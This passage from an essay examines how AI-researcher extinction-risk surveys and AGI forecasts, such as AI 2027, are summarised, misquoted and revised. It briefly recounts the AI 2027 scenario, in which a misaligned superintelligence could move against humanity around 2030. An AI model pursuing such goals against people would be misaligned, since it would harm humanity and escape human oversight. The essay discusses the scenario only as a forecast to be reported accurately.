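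Trends can be quoted selectively in the same way. The HLMI date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The full-automation date moved 48 years closer, but much of that shift reversed an earlier one. From 2016 to 2023 it moved 22 years closer, and the 2016 figure rests on just 97 answers.

### Four questions about catastrophe

The team asked about catastrophe in four ways in 2023. They asked every respondent to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The preprint reports the spread of answers to these direct questions as the interquartile range, the difference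 between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Spread | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | One in ten gave 25% or more | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | Middle half 19 points wide | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | Middle half 29 points wide | 51% |
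| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Middle half 19.9 points wide | 41% |

The journal article says in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. That can't be right, because if 51% had put loss of control above 10%, the median would also be above 10%, and it is exactly 10%. A chart in the same article has the correct wording, "10% or higher". The difference matters because people like round numbers, and many respondents chose exactly 10%.

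The answers about loss of control are also too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet it has the higher median and mean. Grace noticed the same inconsistency in the 2022 medians and suggested that the true median might lie near the divide between 5% and 10%, where a few answers can move the median either way. Means don't jump like that, and the gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific route to disaster probably made disaster easier to imagine.

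The question with five outcomes had the opposite effect. Its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Its answers would be expected to be the highest in the table, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment and the question assumes that HLMI arrives. People seem to rate catastrophe as less likely when they must also assign probability to good outcomes. The two medians were the same, so the wording mostly affected how many people gave high figures.

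A campaigner can therefore accurately quote any share from 38% to 51% from the survey, and someone who wants to reassure people can accurately quote the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Results also go out of date. The slogan about "half of AI researchers" comes from a 2022 result of 48%, but that share fell to 38% when the team repeated the question a year later.

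None of these questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that extinction may make up only a small part of the probability, because some respondents wrote about other disasters and researchers often seem more worried about those. The headline about wiping out humanity left out the question's other outcomes, which may account for most of the probability.

### The people who didn't answer

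The most common complaint about ESPAI is that only 15% of the people it reached took part. AI Impacts replies that this is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but would predict about 10% for a mailing list as long as ESPAI's. A more recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size, had a response rate of 4%.

A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the answers show only that between 8% and 94% of the people with working addresses would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

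People alarmed about AI may have been more likely to reply to the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much this kind of self-selection might affect the results. The event's organisers asked an audience at Harvard a slightly adapted version of ESPAI's general question and got a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to spend time on the subject, though it also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later.

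AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, since some wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations, but it argues that there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or very little thought still gave a median answer of 5% on the questions about extinction or disempowerment. Few people quit in protest, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried, the median would not change.

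The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, had guessed that busy senior researchers would be less likely to answer, and this supports her guess. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers made little difference to the result, since 59% of those who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People in Asia were also somewhat under-represented. Respondents who had earned their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest and gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, so a balanced sample might have given more alarming results.

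These checks can detect a bias that follows employer, region or seniority, but not one that follows opinion alone. Two professors with the same job and citation count may disagree about AI risk, and one of them may delete the invitation for that reason. The result for people who had thought little about the subject is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median, but it can't show how far the median would have fallen if sceptics like Dietterich had taken part. In the 2024 survey, two of the 12 people who explained why they had declined said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

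A modest difference between respondents and non-respondents could move the median. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the median for everyone the team contacted would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents did the same. That nine-point gap is plausible. Only a far larger gap would overturn the finding that many AI researchers consider a catastrophe a real possibility. Attributing the median to "the AI researchers who replied" avoids the problem.

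### Guesses, leading questions and funders

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully, and the team didn't ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, complaining that the questions never specify how AI would cause extinction. AI Impacts largely agrees that the forecasts are rough. It argues that every AI policy already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the survey disproves the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

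That is a fair defence of the survey, and it justifies saying that many researchers are worried, but it gives no reason to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. Almost anyone will give a number when asked. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put the same question to 241 AI models, and each gave a probability too.

People are especially bad at stating small probabilities. In one experiment, researchers showed college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as death from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), and had the graduates give their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. AI Impacts argues persuasively that a researcher who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. Its other argument, that researchers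 who have thought more about the risk give similar or higher figures, is weaker, because they may have thought more about it because they were already worried. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

Asking about extinction may itself suggest that extinction is likely. Dietterich objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which some researchers doubt. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before they saw extinction mentioned. But the mean was 16.2% when a question asked directly about catastrophe and 9% when a question also offered good outcomes, which suggests that Dietterich has a point, at least about averages.

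The last dispute is about funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the team wanted to introduce it. She has also written a long case against the view that AI will cause extinction.

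This answers the charge of rigging better than the charge that the funders' interests shaped the choice of questions. However, the paper contains plenty of results that would not help a campaign for a pause. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% of respondents chose faster and 35% chose slower. And 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The team published these results alongside the extinction figures, and made the questions and anonymised data public. If readers hear only about extinction, whoever chose the quotation bears much of the responsibility.

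### The record since 2023

A survey of forecasts records how a particular group of people answered questions with a particular wording on a particular date. It does not show whether their forecasts are accurate. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

Some of the forecasts can now be checked, most clearly in mathematics. In 2023 the combined forecast gave even odds that AI could prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years, or around 2045. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold the next year. The theorems came sooner than forecast, in a collection of new results by OpenAI's AI that the company released on 6 October 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or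 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the collection.

The exact wording matters as much here as it did for extinction. To meet the full milestone, AI must prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with them. AI has proved such theorems about 19 years earlier than forecast, but a published proof doesn't show who chose the theorem. A separate milestone, given a 50% chance of being reached by about 2050, was to solve a long-standing open problem "without more input from humans". A proof that a mathematician helped to guide would not count.

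Like the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's and Todd's comparisons, ESPAI's respondents underestimated progress, but that doesn't mean their 2047 forecast for HLMI is too late. HLMI requires machines to do every task, and the same respondents gave even odds that AI could install the wiring in a new house by about 2040. Fast progress in proving theorems is weak evidence about how soon AI will do that kind of work. Counting how many of the 39 milestones AI has passed would also overstate its progress, because the team kept every task from the 2016 list, including any that AI could already do.

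Low probabilities are even harder to check. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2025. It wasn't, but an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. In the 2023 survey, they gave it a 10% chance by 2027. Extinction forecasts have no track record at all. The 2023 forecasts reflect what researchers thought before the first of those Olympiad medals, so a sentence quoting them now should include the year of the survey.

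## Reducing a spread of answers to one sentence

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and they answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 90 per cent. A press officer could write at least five accurate headlines from these answers.

| Headline | Basis | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| "Median researcher puts AI catastrophe risk at 7.5%" | Midpoint of the fifth and sixth answers, 5 and 10 | Experts roughly agree on a modest risk |
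| "Researchers put AI catastrophe risk at 19% on average" | Mean of 18.8 | Experts expect almost a one-in-five chance of disaster |
| "Half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" | Five answers of 10 or more | Alarm is widespread |
| "Half of researchers put AI catastrophe risk at 5% or less" | Five answers of 5 or less | The alarm is overdone |
| "One in five researchers sees no risk of AI catastrophe" | Two answers of 0 | Experts can't agree that there is a danger |

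The most worried researcher's answer alone accounts for almost half of the mean. There is still a reasonable case for using the mean, because a minister who has no other information and thinks each of the ten is equally likely to have judged the risk correctly should adopt 18.8% as her own estimate. But most people who hear what researchers believe "on average" will picture a typical researcher, and seven of these ten gave a lower figure than the mean.

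A threshold share, such as "half see at least a 10% chance", depends on where the writer puts the threshold. Six of the ten gave at least 5%, but only three gave more than 10%, because two chose exactly 10%. This kind of headline also contains two percentages, one of people and one of risk, which readers can easily mix up. A median can cause the same confusion. AI Impacts had to explain in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that "median 5%" doesn't mean that 5% of people expect an extremely bad outcome.

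### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

In 2023 campaigners spread the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which reports that the team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences, and that 738 replied, some only in part.

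Two results from that survey could be reported as "half". In the first, 48% of those who answered the question about five long-run outcomes gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5%, and a quarter of respondents gave 0%.

The other result came from the question about human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Mathias Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 162 people answered this question, and exactly 81 of them said 10% or more. Another 149 people answered a version that asked about AI advances in general and didn't mention control. Their median was 5%.

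AI Impacts itself was the first to shorten the wording. Its results page uses the heading "Extinction from AI" for a question that also covers disempowerment. In her announcement, Grace called the two new results "Explicit P(doom)" and put the full questions in footnotes. But right after the 48% figure, she reported that a quarter of respondents answered 0%, and she mentioned that an earlier survey with a similar question had found a median of 2%. The sentences that later spread the claim leave out both the quarter who answered 0% and the 2% median.

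### How the claim changed

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology made the statistic famous in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. Harris told the audience that "50 percent of AI researchers" saw a 10% or greater chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI", according to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. His wording about control shows that he was citing the question that 162 people answered. He presented those respondents as AI researchers in general, and he left out both disempowerment and the fact that the median was half as high when the question didn't mention control. By 11 May more than 1.6 million people had watched the talk on YouTube, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023).

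BroBible's headline also dropped the 10% threshold. Without it, anyone who gave extinction a probability above zero believes that AI "could" cause it. About three-quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some chance, so the headline probably undercounts the people who thought disaster possible. It still sounds more alarming than the survey, because readers will assume that "believe AI could" means more than "gave it 1%".

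On 24 March, the *New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), an essay Harris and Raskin wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They were more careful than Harris had been on stage, attributing the result to "half of those surveyed" and putting disempowerment in brackets after extinction. But they described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". About that many people answered at least part of the survey, several times the number who answered either question about extinction or disempowerment. Respondents had qualified by publishing at a conference, and many had no connection to the leading companies. The essay also described the risk as coming from "future A.I. systems", which matches the general question, but the figure of exactly half comes from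 the question about control.

The description of the respondents matters because the essay opens by comparing AI to an aeroplane that half of "the engineers who built it" give a 10% chance of crashing, a comparison Raskin also used on television. Respondents who run the leading AI projects would be in the position of those engineers, but if the respondents are a mixture of people who publish on machine learning, many are closer to engineers who work on other aircraft. The comparison also changes the question, because a flight is over within hours and the imagined crash has no survivors, whereas the survey question had no deadline and covered outcomes that people could survive.

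Critics attacked the comparison on other grounds. Giansiracusa (2023), a mathematician, objected the next day that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". Sundin argues that the aeroplane in the comparison doesn't exist yet, and that asking AI researchers about it is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. Both objections are good reasons to distrust the 10%, but not to think that the true figure is lower, because not knowing how safe a technology will be doesn't make it safer.

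A television interview that spring summarized the survey briefly and accurately. In the transcript of *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, the presenter says that "nearly half" of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This closely follows the wording of the 48% result, though it omits the median and the zeros.

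Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the broadest version of the claim. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he replaced the aeroplane with an asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that, in a recent survey, "half of AI researchers" had said the same about AI. Later in the essay, he attributed the view to "half of all AI researchers" and mentioned the survey only through a link. Both sentences left out disempowerment and the fact that most of the people contacted hadn't replied. *Time*'s page, last modified in August 2026, still carries both sentences.

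Writers who relied on these versions added errors of their own. A column in the Manila Bulletin reported the result as the opinion of 50% of the AI researchers that Harris and Raskin "spoke to", although the researchers had answered an emailed questionnaire. Two sentences later, the column dropped the qualification and attributed the view to half of AI researchers.

### Testing the rebuttals

Sundin's main objection is that the control question had "a response rate of four percent". He gets this figure by dividing the 162 people who answered it by all 4,271 people contacted. But a survey's response rate counts everyone who took part, which was 738 out of 4,271, or 17%. AI Impacts showed the control question to only some of those 738, and most of those who didn't answer it never saw it.

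Sundin also offers a more generous calculation, dividing 162 by 738 to get 22%, but it has the same flaw. If everyone contacted had replied, AI Impacts had shown the question to 22% of them, and all of those people had answered it, Sundin's first method would still give a response rate of 22%, even though nobody had refused anything.

AI Impacts replies that it chose the recipients at random, and that in 2023 about 95% of respondents answered some version of the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. That answers the objection about the 4% figure, but 162 answers is still a small sample. Chance alone could easily move the result eight percentage points either way, so "half" might have been anything from 42% to 58%.

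The 2023 survey repeated the question with 661 people, four times as many as before, and 51% gave at least 10%. The result that Sundin dismissed as resting on too few answers therefore held up, while the 48% result, which rested on 559 answers, fell to 38%.

The 4% may not apply to what Tegmark wrote. Sundin assumes that Tegmark was quoting the control question, but Tegmark's sentences don't mention control, and they link to a page whose summary features the 48%. For the question behind the 48%, Sundin's method would give 13%.

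Several of his other criticisms are correct. The *New York Times* essay did overstate the number and standing of the respondents, and Harris did choose the version of the question with the higher median. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* makes a similar complaint about the talk, which it says used the survey three times, and calls the claim "FALSE". That is fair if the claim is that half of more than 700 top researchers gave this answer. But half of a much smaller group did give it, so it is more accurate to say that the talk reported a real result and misdescribed who the respondents were.

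Sundin's title errs in the opposite direction. Most of the people contacted didn't reply, so the survey can't establish whether half of all AI researchers hold this view.

Sundin also makes the kind of claim he criticises. His summary reports that "twice as many believed in a good outcome than a bad one", based on the 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance and the 50 who gave an extremely bad one that much. The summary leaves out the respondents who did neither, at least 399 of 559, or 71%. Sundin then suggests, with some irony, the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!", adding the mean probability of an extremely good outcome, 24%, to the 26% for an outcome that is merely good on balance. AI Impacts did the same sum for the two bad outcomes and got 31%. Sundin warns readers against drawing such conclusions from the survey, but the claim about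 twice as many people appears at the top of his article without the warning.

### Newer versions

When AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, news sites made new mistakes, some of which made researchers sound less worried than they were. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but that was the median, and the mean was 16.2%. Gizmodo wrote that roughly half of the researchers who leaned towards optimism gave bad outcomes a "non-zero" chance, but 48% of them had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

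The Washington Examiner's headline *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) gives a threshold but not the share of respondents whose answers met it. The article explains that a majority answered 5% or more, but anyone who reads only the headline will think that researchers in general set 5% as the minimum. On the question about long-run outcomes, 42% answered less than 5%. The headline also uses the word "superintelligence", but the survey asked about machines that outperform human workers at every task, which is a less demanding standard.

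Some campaigners now word the older survey more carefully than Harris and Tegmark did. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the MIRI authors' book, attributes the 48% to "respondents" and quotes the answer option exactly. But the page calls the 738 people "attendees" of the two conferences, although AI Impacts selected authors, and it doesn't mention that only 559 of them answered this question. More seriously, it uses the older survey even though a much larger one had put the share at 38% by the time the book came out in 2025. It also omits that a quarter of respondents gave 0%.

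PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* uses the mean. It says that AI researchers "on average" see a 14% chance of "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" once somebody builds superintelligence, then asks whether readers would join a test flight with those odds. The 14% matches the 2022 survey, but the survey's option was "extremely bad", so PauseAI's wording is slightly milder. Like the Washington Examiner, PauseAI also substitutes superintelligence for the survey's less demanding definition. The same question produced a mean of 9% in 2023, so an up-to-date version of the test flight comparison would use that figure.

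None of this is a public correction. PauseAI's *FAQ* comes closest, since it gives the 5% median alongside the mean, but a visitor who reads only the page about superintelligence won't see it.

### A sentence that keeps the disagreement

AI Impacts argues that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, whichever version of the question is used. Someone who gives a 5% chance within 100 years must give at least 5% over all time, and someone who gives a 5% chance from loss of control must give at least 5% from all causes together. The logic is sound, and the claim holds up better than "half say 10%" when the question's wording changes. But "at least 5%" has the same weakness as the Examiner's headline, since many readers will take it as a minimum that researchers agree on.

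A better sentence would include who answered, what they were estimating, where the middle lies and how far people were from agreeing. The general question in the 2023 survey makes this fairly easy:

"In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power; half said 5% or less, and 47% said 10% or more."

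In this sentence, "half said 5% or less" conveys the median without using the word, which many readers don't know. The last clause shows that most of the other half gave at least twice that figure. The sentence includes both the figure an advocate would prefer to quote alone and the one a sceptic would.

At 37 words it is too long for many uses. The number of respondents can go first, since 1,321 is a large enough sample that few readers would think differently for knowing it. The description of the outcome can also be shorter:

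"Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the risk of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or less, and 47% put it at 10% or more."

That takes 29 words, and further cuts would make the sentence misleading. Removing "who answered a 2023 survey" extends the result to the whole field and makes an old opinion look current. Removing "or permanent disempowerment" assigns the whole probability to extinction. Removing one of the two percentages at the end is the most tempting cut because the sentence stays true, but the writer must then choose again between "half say 5% or less" and "nearly half say 10% or more", which give readers opposite impressions of the same survey.

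A writer with room for only one figure should use the median: "In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%." This is accurate about the middle of the group but suggests far more agreement than there was, so the next sentence needs to give the spread. In a headline that stands alone, it is better to leave out the figure and write "AI researchers disagree widely about extinction risk".

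## Publishing a forecast date and revising it

One person's forecast of when AGI will arrive is a spread of probabilities, much like a survey's answers, and a year in a title shows only one point of it. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 12% | 41% |
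| 2030 | 10% | 51% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 24% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | |

The most likely single year for AGI to arrive, the *mode*, is 2027, but a report called "AGI in 2027" would still have an 85% chance of being wrong. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The title "AGI in 2030" would better convey when AGI becomes more likely than not to have arrived, but AGI is less likely to arrive in 2030 itself than in 2027.

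These dates also move as time passes. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The probabilities for the remaining periods must now add up to 100%, so each rises by the same proportion. The most likely year becomes 2028, at about 16%. If the 24% for 2031 to 2035 is spread evenly across those years, the median moves from 2030 to 2032. A newspaper could report that the forecaster had pushed back the AGI forecast by two years, although the forecaster has not changed how likely each remaining year is relative to the others.

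### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast with a year in its title, was published on 3 April 2025 and tells a detailed story of how AI might develop. In its scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In early 2027 they become *superhuman coders*, which AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as AI that does the best human coder's work on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The coders speed up the research that produces their successors. AI passes human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, while the United States and China race each other and neglect safety. If the AI has the wrong goals, it could move against humanity as early as 2030. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows.

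*AI 2027* called its scenario a "best guess", but 2027 was not the median estimate of anyone on the team. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write it, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the period of runaway progress, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that the others' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

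The chance that the whole story would come true was far lower. Eli Lifland, another author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026) that they tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, but had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals they chose for the AI.

Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When the authors released a new forecasting model at the end of the year, several newspapers reported it as a retreat. *Inc*'s headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which misstates both what was predicted for 2027 and how confidently. The scenario places the intelligence explosion in 2027 and the danger to humanity later.

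AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists errors in newspaper coverage. The *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post* and *Daily Mirror* had compared the old mode with a new figure calculated from median settings, which is like comparing the invented forecaster's 2027 with the same forecaster's 2030 and reporting a three-year delay. The four newspapers had also treated the date shown by default on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's settings. The two men's medians for AGI were four years apart at the time.

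Kokotajlo did move his median for AGI later, though, from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months. He and his co-authors also admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode "very prominently". On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they finally added a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year. Journalists were careless in making the comparison, but the scenario's title encouraged it.

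### The critique of the models

The scenario came with technical appendices and computer code for estimating when superhuman coders would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both.

The models relied on *time horizons*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that AI succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The modellers started from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, to which they gave roughly 40% of the probability, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The total time for endless doublings is then

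4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it is at the start. A Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still put the likeliest arrival of superhuman coders in mid-2026. The original simulations varied many of their inputs but always kept the 10%, which was among the most important. titotal then fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points. It matched them about as well and gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030, where the first kind of curve gave infinity.

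The graph that most people saw didn't come from either model. It appeared on the scenario's website, and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it online to show that newly released AI systems were close to the predicted curve. Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction". The website's version plotted one system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the figure in the models was 10%. Later versions fixed the data points, but the curve still didn't come from the models. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the models. After checking it against real simulations, he agreed that it wasn't representative.

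Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland promised to correct the graph in future, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and awarded titotal $500. He kept the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He argued that forecasters have to estimate important factors even where data are missing, and that nobody had published a better model. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't move his median much, then added that it might. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

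Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was high quality. The critique undermines the impression that calculations produced the date more than it undermines the date itself. Lifland's own median for superhuman coders was already 2030, later than either of his models gave, because he didn't fully trust them. Advocates should have described the forecast as the judgement of experienced people who had also built models. Anyone told that the year rested on extensive research and code would have given it more weight than the forecasters did.

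### How the dates moved

The forecasts cover several milestones that would arrive at different times, so readers can tell whether a forecaster has changed their mind only by comparing dates for the same milestone. In these forecasts, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers and no AI.

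| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | | 2030 |
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
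| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The later forecast dates in 2025 followed a year without the leap in AI progress that some forecasters had thought possible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. But AI had not come close to the eight-hour horizon that very rapid progress might have brought by that August. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt.

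The dates moved earlier again in spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. New METR data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Other people can check the first reason against METR's figures but not the second, which depends on Kokotajlo's judgment of the model.

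In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two further methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. From then on, the authors' dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. They had previously left this vague, so a reader who compares an August date with one from 2025 should allow for the change.

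### The revision of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their sharpest revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026. All six now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the six, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

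Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier and described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that its models' combined test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version omits the evidence for this.

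Four-fifths of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and his co-authors estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They projected the new rate forward in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The text of their post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", warns of possible errors in the modelling and makes the forecast conditional on nobody slowing down. Readers who see only the title will miss the condition and take "will" to mean more than "probably". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, kept the uncertainty in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The subtitle begins "If acceleration compounds" and describes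 the extrapolation as "naive".

In the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), an article on a defence news site, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Like ControlAI's "could arrive before 2030", this wording is compatible with almost any probability. Superintelligence is also a later milestone than the superhuman AI researcher that the six authors thought likely in 2027.

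In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that many people were revising their dates after the METR report. He agreed with the direction of the revisions but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence that year as expected rather than merely possible.

### Crying wolf

Critics say that people who publish dates for AGI are crying wolf, and they can point to many failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists examples going back to 1958. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

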